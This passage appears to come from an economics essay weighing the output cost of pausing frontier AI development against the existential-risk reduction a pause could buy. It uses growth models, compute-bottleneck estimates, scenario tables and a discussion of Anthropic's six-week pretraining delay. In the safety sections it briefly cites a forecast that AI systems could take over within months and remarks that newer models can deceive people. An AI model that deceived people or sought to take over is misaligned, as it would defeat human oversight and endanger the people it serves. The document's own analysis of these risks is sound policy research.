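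FAI's argument about demand is harder to answer by pointing to more automation. A pizzeria can keep improving its ovens, but customers eventually have enough pizza and want hamburgers, which better pizza ovens do little to improve. Better AI also will not remove a bottleneck if buyers prefer human work. Machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earned over $17 an hour in 2023 because their customers were rich enough to want a person behind the counter.

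Even so, FAI expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before growth settles down again. It doubts only that growth could stay at 30% a year. It doesn't think China's growth of 10% to 15% shows otherwise, because China started from a much lower level and could copy existing technology. So even if the essay is right, a pause could still reduce growth considerably for a decade or two.

### Human and organisational change

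Besides buyers' preferences, how quickly people and organisations adapt could limit AI's benefits. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of adaptation will determine the pace of change more than progress in AI will. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published earlier by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both transformed society.

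People who expect bottlenecks to limit growth mainly cite medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years, and they can't be skipped because regulators require them and an untested drug could hurt people. A tenfold increase in the number of candidate drugs would mostly lengthen the queue for trials.

Kapoor and colleagues do not treat such limits as permanent. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators might approve drugs faster without lowering safety. They also criticise people who protect existing institutions for their own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

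They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The recent wave of AI proofs in mathematics fits this pattern.

This supports the view that AI's benefits will arrive later than its capabilities, but it does not provide an estimate of growth. Fort and colleagues suggest that slow adoption may already have reduced growth in recent decades, though growth has continued.

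### Computing power in AI research

AI companies can adopt their own inventions within days, so slow institutions matter less to AI research than to medicine. But researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which requires computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. During a rapid software explosion, companies would have little time to build more chips, so researchers would be limited to roughly the computing power they already had.

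*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models AI research with a CES function that combines researchers and computing power for experiments, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by designing better experiments, and progress can accelerate as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an intelligence explosion without AI.

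They estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

Whitfill and Wu then measured the same input as the number of experiments a company could run with models as large as its best one. This gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the company can also run more large experiments.

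The estimates conflict because the best models grew so quickly. Computing became cheaper per unit, but experiments on models of the latest size became more expensive, even relative to wages. The disagreement is therefore about whether lessons from small models usually hold for large ones. If they do, computing power is a much weaker bottleneck. AI could also ease the bottleneck by predicting the results of large experiments from small ones better than people do.

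The data are too poor to say which estimate is right. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong.

The assumed ratio is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%. The higher estimate of σ is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, although the margin of error includes 1.

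Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on substitution inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power to see how much each matters.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress is already self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They calculated that this would require each additional point on an index of AI capabilities to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, after the index had risen 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the effect.

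This is compatible with the speedup METR found at Anthropic, which could be a one-off. The effect per point also seems to be increasing, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that a self-sustaining acceleration will begin soon.

### Automating the bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how fast AI would need to take over new tasks in AI research.

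In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do put a ceiling on research. The ceiling rises as AI takes over more of these tasks, because the same number of people can concentrate on those that remain. With a σ of 0.61, halving the share of human-only tasks raises the ceiling about sixfold. Progress can therefore keep accelerating without AI ever automating research completely.

Tadepalli measures the speed of automation using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person takes. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

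After removing the part of this progress that came from more computing power, Tadepalli finds that AI is taking over research tasks about 3.5 times as fast as continued acceleration requires. Using Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 in the same formula lowers the figure to about 1.9 times, still fast enough for acceleration to continue.

The assumed speed of automation therefore matters more than the strength of the weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in the first year. Tadepalli's figures imply that better software alone lets AI take over about 69% of the remaining AI research tasks each year.

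Both could be roughly right, because the economy includes work such as nursing and construction, while AI research is done largely on computers. But METR's tests consist of self-contained tasks, and the papers that Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers rejected suggest AI is worse at open-ended research, so the 69% figure is probably too high.

Slow efficiency gains could still prevent an explosion, because AI companies also need each chip to do more and more research. Otherwise, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is improving only 1.07 times as fast as necessary. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against treating that figure as a probability.

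His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. The model is a good reply to the claim that a few human tasks will hold back AI research, but it does not address Whitfill and Wu's question about experiments.

### What modest growth would mean for a pause

If bottlenecks keep growth close to its historical rate, a short pause will sacrifice little growth. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, faster automation makes people only 13% richer by 2060 than they would otherwise be, and a pause of a year or two would delay only part of that gain.

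A very long pause could still be expensive. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. The loss would have been small at first and grown as the remaining human tasks increasingly held back the economy. A pause on better AI would be less drastic, since firms could still use existing models to automate new tasks.

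Bottlenecks may also make a pause less useful. If a shortage of computing power slows AI research, dangerous capabilities will take longer to arrive, and safety researchers will get some of the extra time a pause is meant to provide.

Whether a bottleneck also limits AI's dangers depends on where it is. Clinical trials and cautious hospitals delay AI's benefits, but they don't stop an AI system from breaking into a computer network. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner. Growth requires people to strengthen nearly every weak link, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. Jones gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

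AI could also become much better at AI research while the rest of the economy barely changes. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, because computers can easily check many improvements to algorithms. In that case, a pause would sacrifice little and might prevent a great deal of harm, even though the danger would not appear in growth figures. Slow growth is therefore weak evidence that a pause is unnecessary. Evidence that AI research itself was slowing for lack of computing power would be stronger.

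Even if a pause had little effect on GDP, it could delay treatments that matter greatly to patients. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises a paper by Jones, suggests that AI may help researchers make faster progress against diseases such as cancer. But if clinical trials are the bottleneck, a year without better AI would delay new drugs by less than a year, because researchers would still have a queue of candidates to test.

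## How much output a pause would cost

AI would continue to add to output during a pause on better AI, because most of the gains from existing models have yet to arrive. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a technology with many uses usually improves and gets cheaper first, then firms adopt it, and measured productivity rises only later. A pause would interrupt the first step, while the other two would continue.

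### What would continue during a pause

Guthmann lists several kinds of progress that could continue during a halt to frontier training. People could adapt existing models each year with perhaps a hundredth of the computing power originally used to train them. They could also improve the software that gives models access to tools, reorganise companies around AI, and run data centres more efficiently. A pause would forgo only the growth that better models would add to this progress, so forecasts that compare the economy with AI to the economy without it overstate the cost of a short pause.

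Existing models could be used much more widely. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, 2026) found that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* (2025) calculates how much existing models could raise US productivity growth if they never improved. Anthropic used its model Claude to estimate, from 100,000 user conversations, how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%. If the whole US economy adopted the same models over ten years, labour productivity would grow an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, and TFP an extra 1.1 points.

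This estimate is probably too high for the models of 2025. It leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation, and controlled trials have found much smaller savings, with AI slowing people down in some cases. Claude's time estimates are also imprecise. On software tasks of known length, they had a correlation of 0.44 with the true times, though the developers' own estimates did little better, at 0.50. On the other hand, a pause that began now would leave people with much better models than those of 2025.

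A more cautious figure follows from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In its model, AI's effect on TFP is roughly

labour's share of income × share of tasks within AI's reach × share of those tasks done with AI × gain per task

For mid-2026, the paper puts these at 0.60, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.30, which multiply to a gain of about 0.25%. If people used AI every time they did a task within its reach, the third number would rise to 1 and the gain to about 2.5%. The nine-tenths of that gain still to come, spread over ten years, would add a little over 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

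The two estimates differ mainly in the gain per task. One uses a logarithmic gain of 0.30, which means people get about 35% more done per hour. Anthropic's conversations imply a logarithmic gain of 1.6, or about five times as much done per hour. Putting 1.6 into the formula raises the total to 13%, close to the 11% that Anthropic's figures imply over a decade.

The same disagreement explains the best-known low estimate. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add only about 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. *AI Economics* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's estimates and finds that in both, AI can affect 18–20% of total wages. But Acemoglu's estimate uses laboratory experiments in which AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, whereas the data on actual use behind Anthropic's estimates imply 9 to 12 times. Acemoglu's figure is now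 mainly of historical interest, because it is based on much weaker models.

Existing models could therefore add about 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth during a pause. The lower figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because it counts only tasks people already used Claude for in late 2025.

### What AI has added so far

Little of this shows up in the statistics. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". The think tank CSIS makes a similar point in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. US labour productivity grew about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but TFP grew only 0.07% when adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and machines.

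AI has so far affected the economy mainly through spending. Data centres and their equipment cost about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimates that the building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices has led people to spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6%.

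A pause could reverse these gains if it made investors doubt that AI companies would earn enough to justify their share prices. Furman calculates that an end to both booms would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. This loss could come sooner than any loss from slower technological progress. But it would be temporary, since lower interest rates would encourage other investment, such as housing. It would also be smaller if companies kept building data centres to run existing models.

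### Forecasts for the next few years

Most economists expect AI to raise growth only slightly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected US growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030, while official and private forecasts were typically 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term.

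Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance. Their median forecast for that scenario was growth of 3.3% a year up to 2030 and 3.5% by 2050. The AI specialists expected 5.3% by 2050. The respondents disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

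The survey closed in February 2026, before AI systems solved dozens of famous mathematical problems, so respondents might now consider rapid progress more likely. That alone would not change their forecasts much, because even in the rapid scenario the median economist expected AI to add only one or two percentage points to growth.

Korinek and colleagues give a wider range but don't assign probabilities. In their three scenarios for 2030, the US economy grows 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year, compared with 2% without AI. They also surveyed nearly 11,000 US adults about what AI would be able to do, and the median answers implied growth of about 5.3%.

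Falling research productivity plays almost no part in these scenarios. Korinek and colleagues use Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β, about 3.1. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Most of the growth comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply. Korinek and colleagues consider the 0.6% a likely lower bound because they leave out some ways in which research and automation could speed each other up.

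People at AI companies often predict faster growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Amodei thinks AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considers 30% possible. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would require growth of 16.6% a year.

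The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues can also show how much continued adoption matters. Suppose a one-year pause before 2030 delays improvements in AI by a year, but firms keep adopting AI on schedule. The formula for AI's effect on TFP then gives the losses in the third column of the table. The last column shows the losses if adoption is also delayed by a year.

| Scenario | GDP growth in 2030 | TFP lost in 2030 if only AI's abilities slip | TFP lost in 2030 if adoption slips too |
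|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% |

Continued adoption avoids between two-fifths and three-fifths of the loss. This range is an approximate calculation from the paper's parameters, not a result that Korinek and colleagues report. It assumes that weaker models would spread as quickly as better ones, which is optimistic because firms may have less reason to adopt weaker models.

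The loss would also be easy to overlook at first. The scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027, so a pause in 2027 would barely reduce output that year, even if the extreme scenario were true. Most of the loss would appear around 2030.

### Three cases of a one-year pause

The scenarios stop in 2030, so they do not show how long the loss from a pause would last. The three cases below illustrate this with round numbers. They are not forecasts and do not come from the studies above. In each case, the economy grows 2% a year during the pause, and AI then has the effect it would otherwise have had a year earlier. The 2% leaves out any extra growth from existing models, so the estimated losses are more likely to be too high than too low.

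Suppose first that better AI raises growth from 2% to 2.5%, roughly the median forecast in Karger and colleagues' survey. A year without the extra growth makes a difference of

1.025 / 1.02 = 1.005

Without the pause, output would be about 0.5% higher, and it would stay 0.5% higher as long as later growth was the same with or without the pause. The loss is the same if AI is needed to keep growth from falling. Conversable Economist raises this possibility, noting that electricity, computers and the other great inventions of the past 150 years may all have been necessary just to sustain 2% growth. If growth would be 1.5% without better AI and 2% with it, a year's pause would again lower output by about 0.5%.

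The second case is the one-off tenfold rise in research effort discussed earlier, with β = 3 and normal TFP growth of 1.5% a year. The rise eventually makes TFP 2.15 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

A tenfold increase is large but conceivable. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the chips of early 2026 could run as many AI researchers as there are human researchers, assuming software as efficient as the brain. If computing power keeps growing at its recent pace, there could be enough for nine times as many in less than three years. Bottlenecks such as experiments could make the increase smaller.

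The idea production function shows how fast TFP would rise. Let z be A^β divided by the value it would have on its new steady path. Because research effort is ten times as high, that value is ten times as high too, so z starts at 0.1. It then approaches 1 according to

z(t) = 1 − 0.9 · e^(−0.045t)

where t is the number of years since the increase. The rate of 0.045 is β times the normal growth rate of TFP. A one-year pause makes everything happen a year later, so after t years TFP without the pause is higher by a factor of

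(z(t) / z(t−1))^(1/3)

After one year, z has risen from 0.1 to 0.14 and the factor is 1.12, so TFP would be 12% higher without the pause. The gap shrinks to 4% after five years, 2% after ten and 1% after twenty, and eventually closes.

Finally, suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, the low end of Amodei's range. Output would then be permanently 7.8% higher without the pause (1.10 / 1.02 ≈ 1.078).

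One can compare temporary and permanent losses by converting each into a constant percentage loss that would be equally bad. The last row of the next table does this, giving each year 2% less weight than the year before. The table's percentages show how much higher output, or TFP in the middle column, would be without the pause.

| | Growth rises to 2.5% | Research effort rises tenfold | Growth rises to 10% |
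|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 0.5% | 12% | 7.8% |
| After 10 years | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| After 50 years | 0.5% | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| Equivalent permanent loss | 0.5% | 1.2% | 7.8% |

In the case of a tenfold increase in research, a pause causes the largest first-year loss but a much smaller lasting loss than in the 10% growth case. A discount rate of 1% instead of 2%, which gives distant years more weight, would reduce the equivalent permanent loss in the tenfold case from 1.2% to 0.7%, because most of the loss comes early. The figures in the other two columns would stay the same.

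In the research case, lower productivity also discourages investment, so the loss of output could be up to half as large again as the loss of TFP, or about 1.9% instead of 1.2%. But the calculation assumes that inventions raise productivity immediately. If they took ten years to spread, the whole loss would come ten years later, and discounting would reduce it by about a fifth.

### How long fast growth lasts

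The permanent loss in the case of 10% growth depends on growth staying at 10% forever, which is impossible. If growth instead stays at 10% for 20 years and then returns to 2%, an economy that pauses for a year starts and finishes its fast growth a year later. In that last year it grows 10% while one that didn't pause grows 2%, so it catches up completely. The equivalent permanent loss falls from 7.8% to about 2.5%.

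The extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues' paper is probably a temporary boom of this kind. In their model, AI affects only mental work, which employs 62% of workers. Once AI did all of that work, growth could stay fast only if AI kept getting better at it or robots took over physical work too.

Growth of 15% would also benefit people very unequally. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than without AI, but owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income and total labour income barely changes. Almost 18% of office and professional workers are unemployed. A pause would delay that unemployment along with the growth. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about 9% of GDP could fully compensate the workers who lose, but they note that past transfers in response to new technology have been much smaller. Without such transfers, the output lost to a pause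 would be a poor measure of what most workers would lose.

### Longer pauses and slower progress

The cost grows with the length of the pause, at a different rate in each of the three cases. The table below again shows how much higher output, or TFP in the research case, would be without the pause.

| Length of pause | Growth of 2.5% | Tenfold research effort, when the pause ends | Tenfold research effort, ten years after it ends | Growth of 10% |
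|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 12% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 years | 2.5% | 41% | 8% | 46% |
| 10 years | 5% | 62% | 14% | 113% |
| 30 years | 16% | 97% | 26% | 860% |

If AI raises growth only to 2.5%, even ten years without better models would leave output only about 5% lower than it would otherwise be. In the research case, doubling the length of a pause less than doubles the loss at its end, because the first years of extra research bring the most progress. At 10% growth, each year of a pause adds more to the loss than the year before. The figures for 30 years also leave out slowing growth, which could lower TFP by another 15%.

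A slowdown that lasts many years can cost more than a brief halt. If growth were 9% instead of 10%, the trade Amodei described, output after ten years would be about 9% lower. That is slightly more than the loss from a complete one-year pause in the 10% growth case.

Milder measures would cost much less. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by up to three days. If it delays useful capabilities by three days too, the cost is about 0.06% of output, even if AI would raise growth to 10%. The group expects a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to cause a two-month delay, which would cost about 1.3% of output if AI would raise growth to 10%, but less than 0.1% if AI would raise it only to 2.5%.

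Progress might also be faster than usual after a pause. During the pause, researchers could keep finding better training methods with small experiments and companies could keep building data centres, so they could train much larger models as soon as it ended. Suppose AI would raise growth to 10%. To make up all the lost ground in the five years after a one-year pause, the economy would have to grow about 11.7% a year. If it did, the equivalent permanent loss would be about 0.4% instead of 7.8%.

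But the same rapid catch-up could undo part of the pause's safety benefit, since more capable models would arrive in quick succession. A pause that also restricted chips and research on algorithms would prevent most of this catch-up, so it would reduce output more.

### Pauses that never end

A permanent pause would reduce output far more than a temporary one. If better AI would raise research effort tenfold, pausing permanently would eventually leave TFP less than half as high as it would otherwise be. At the same 2% discount rate, this is as bad as losing 46% of TFP every year from now on, compared with 1.2% for a one-year delay.

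Diminishing returns explain why the delay reduces output so little. When the pause ends, the economy that paused still has the easier discoveries ahead of it, so its TFP grows 15% a year at first, while growth in the economy that did not pause has already slowed to about 11%. This slowdown comes sooner when β is high. With a β of 1, the gap after ten years would be 5.5% instead of 2.2%, and the equivalent permanent loss would be about 2.8% instead of 1.2%.

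TFP catches up only if the pause ends. If the pause is permanent, the tenfold increase in research never comes, and the gap keeps growing until TFP is 54% lower than it would be without a pause. Growth from human research also fades faster when β is high. Suppose research effort would keep growing 4.5% a year after the tenfold increase with better AI, but would not grow at all without it. With β = 3, TFP after 50 years would be about three times as high with better AI as without it.

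A high β reduces the absolute loss of output from both delaying and abandoning AI, but even with a β of 3, the loss from abandonment would be very large. With a β of 1, it would be larger still, because a tenfold rise in research effort would eventually raise TFP tenfold.

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) of the research organisation RAND compared a "Tool World", where AI only ever assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace workers and researchers and copy itself. These resemble futures with and without a permanent restriction. Sytsma ran many simulations of an economic growth model from 2025 to 2045, varying assumptions such as how much computing power one AI worker needs. The economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average in Agent World than in Tool World and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045.

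A few extreme simulations raise these averages. The median difference in growth was 2.6 percentage points, which makes an economy only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. In about 2% of simulations, the economy with tools grew faster, mainly because the AI agents were inefficient and short of computing power. At the other extreme, growth was at least 25 points faster by 2045 in simulations where AI agents made up 90% or more of the research workforce.

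Sytsma's model assumes that AI agents are safe and that the economy adapts to them without major costs, so it gives an upper bound on the benefits. The comparison with a pause is also inexact, because Tool World allows better assistants but no autonomous agents, whereas a pause would stop better assistants and leave today's agents in use.

Permanent pauses cost so much that even a small chance of a temporary pause becoming permanent matters. If each year counts 2% less than the one before, delaying a benefit by one year costs about 2% of its total value. This holds in all three cases because the pause delays the same stream of benefits by a year. A 2% chance that a one-year pause never ends therefore doubles its expected cost, and a 10% chance makes it about six times as high.

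A temporary pause could last longer than planned. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different species, but Germany announced a three-month moratorium on extending the lives of its nuclear plants in 2011 and later closed them all. A fixed end date helps only if governments keep to it, and they would be under pressure to extend a pause if nobody could show that the next models were safe.

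Governments could still end a pause after extending it, however, so an extension would not make it permanent. In the research case, a ten-year pause costs about nine times as much as a one-year pause, and a permanent one costs about fifty times as much. The expected cost of a pause therefore depends heavily on the rules for ending it, and for a short pause these rules may matter more than the value of β.

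## How much safety a pause would buy

A pause makes people safer only if they use the time to lower the risk from the AI that follows. The gain depends on κ (kappa), the rate at which each year of pause cuts existential risk. If the risk without a pause is p, the risk with one is

p · e^(−κT)

where T is the number of years by which the pause delays dangerous AI. With a risk of 10% and a κ of 20% a year, a one-year delay lowers the risk to 8.2%, so it removes about two percentage points. Later years remove less because less risk is left. The risk falls to 3.7% after five years and 1.4% after ten. With a κ of 2%, it would take ten years to remove the same two points.

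Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a pause would reduce risk. There are only opinions, and they imply very different values of κ. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If that means halving the risk in 18 months, κ is about 46% a year. Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready* that even decades might not be enough time to prepare. If it took 20 years to halve the risk, κ would be about 3.5% a year.

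Lifland is closer to the second view. The AI Futures Project does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, which means getting an AI far more capable than people to reliably do what people intend. It expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

### Returns to safety research

Like other research, safety research may have diminishing returns. Suppose that the risk halves each time the total amount of safety research ever done quadruples. κ then depends on the percentage that each year of a pause adds to that total. If all past safety research equals two years of work at today's pace, another year adds 50% and cuts the risk by 18%, which corresponds to a κ of 20%. The tenth year adds only 9%, so κ falls to about 4%. After ten years, a risk that started at 10% would be 4.1%, compared with 1.4% if κ had stayed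 at 20%.

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why an extra year is worth more in a young field. Total US research effort has grown 4.3% a year since the 1930s, so all the research since then equals roughly 23 years at the present pace. Another year adds only about 4% to that total.

A pause could also increase safety research by freeing people and computing power. If effort tripled, the risk in this example would fall by 37% in the first year instead of 18%. That assumes newcomers are as good at safety research as the people already doing it. Ekerdt and Wu's results for research in general suggest they might not be.

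Safety researchers may also run out of things to learn from existing models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria", but he considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

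Karnofsky disagreed in 2023, writing that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from existing models. Neither man is disinterested, since Amodei runs a company that a pause would have restricted, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Amodei is right about 2023, κ was close to zero then and has risen since, and it could rise again with the next generation of models.

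### Pausing now or later

If AI could do most safety research, a year of pause would produce much more of it. This is the main argument for pausing later. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when smarter AI can help with alignment and governance, and when going too fast is most dangerous.

Suppose AI eventually makes safety research ten times as fast. In the example above, a one-year pause then would add ten years of work at today's pace and cut the risk by 59%, whereas a one-year pause now would cut it by 18%. The later pause would produce ten times as much research but, because of diminishing returns, would be only about three times as valuable. Waiting would be better only if the later pause were at least a third as likely to happen as the earlier one, and if nothing went irreversibly wrong in the meantime.

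MichaelDickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, doubts that people would manage to pause later. AI that can do most jobs would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard against stopping. It could also change the economy so much that earlier plans would no longer work.

MichaelDickens also expects AI to speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure and AI tends to be best at measurable tasks. Inspectors would also find it harder to catch people breaking the rules if one person in a garage could do research that used to need a team of PhDs. But MichaelDickens admits that the public already dislikes AI and that job losses could create the political will for a pause.

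The two sides have less to disagree about than they did in mid-2026. In July, forecasters at the AI Futures Project had median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates coding. They agreed that aggressive slowing should start by then, but some thought starting immediately would be clearly good and others thought it neutral or only slightly good. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers, unless people deliberately slowed it down. By December, Lifland was calling for a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible.

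In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If this forecast is right, governments have little time left to choose between an early and a late pause. MichaelDickens notes that AI may already have reached human level by the time politicians agree on a pause.

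### When only some developers pause

A pause by one country gains time only until another catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that US companies are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms. A US pause would therefore gain about a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

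A pause could also make the outcome worse if the most careful developers stop and others continue. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives an example in which AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. If the careful company pauses and that competitor takes the lead, the risk doubles from 20% to 40%, and κ is negative.

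This example assumes that the competitor would not use the extra time either, and it leaves out theft. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies could not currently stop a foreign government from stealing their models, so racing ahead might soon give China the same capabilities. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous stage.

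Rapid catch-up after a pause could also cancel some of the gain. Karnofsky warns that it might intensify the international race if a ban covered large training runs but not algorithms or chips. An international agreement could leave even more computing power unused, which could cause a very rapid jump in capabilities if the agreement collapsed.

Karnofsky still thought that a US ban on larger training runs would probably be good if the public broadly supported it and it lasted until scientists could show how to limit the risks. Part of the benefit would be the signal to other countries. He thought a ban by executive order would be bad if companies could easily evade it and the next president was likely to lift it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

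### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 shows how small the effect of a partial pause can be. The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects such as alignment.

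Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates it.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks is a large part of a company's lead over its rivals, so the delay could cost Anthropic a lot commercially. But dangerous capabilities would arrive six weeks later only if research also stopped for six weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay does not cover all of the company's research and development. Researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than one started in November.

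The unused improvements that build up in this way are called an algorithmic overhang. Partly to avoid one, annawang (2026) proposes letting training continue but restricting the use of new models inside the company, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*.

A waiting period of this kind slows research because companies have to keep using an older model to build the next one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model with waits of different lengths. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to every new model, and slower research on one model also postpones the next.

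The table shows how much risk each delay would remove if the risk started at 10% and κ were 20% a year.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Risk removed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | 0.01 |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | 37 days | 0.2 |
| 60-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | 126 days | 0.7 |
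| US companies stop until China catches up | about a year | 1.8 |

Even the 60-day wait is much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. The table also leaves out how people use the time. If Anthropic's 100 transferred employees stayed in their new jobs for only six weeks, they would still do more than 11 person-years of work, which could easily matter more than a delay of two or three days.

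Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

### The AI Futures Project's plan for US developers

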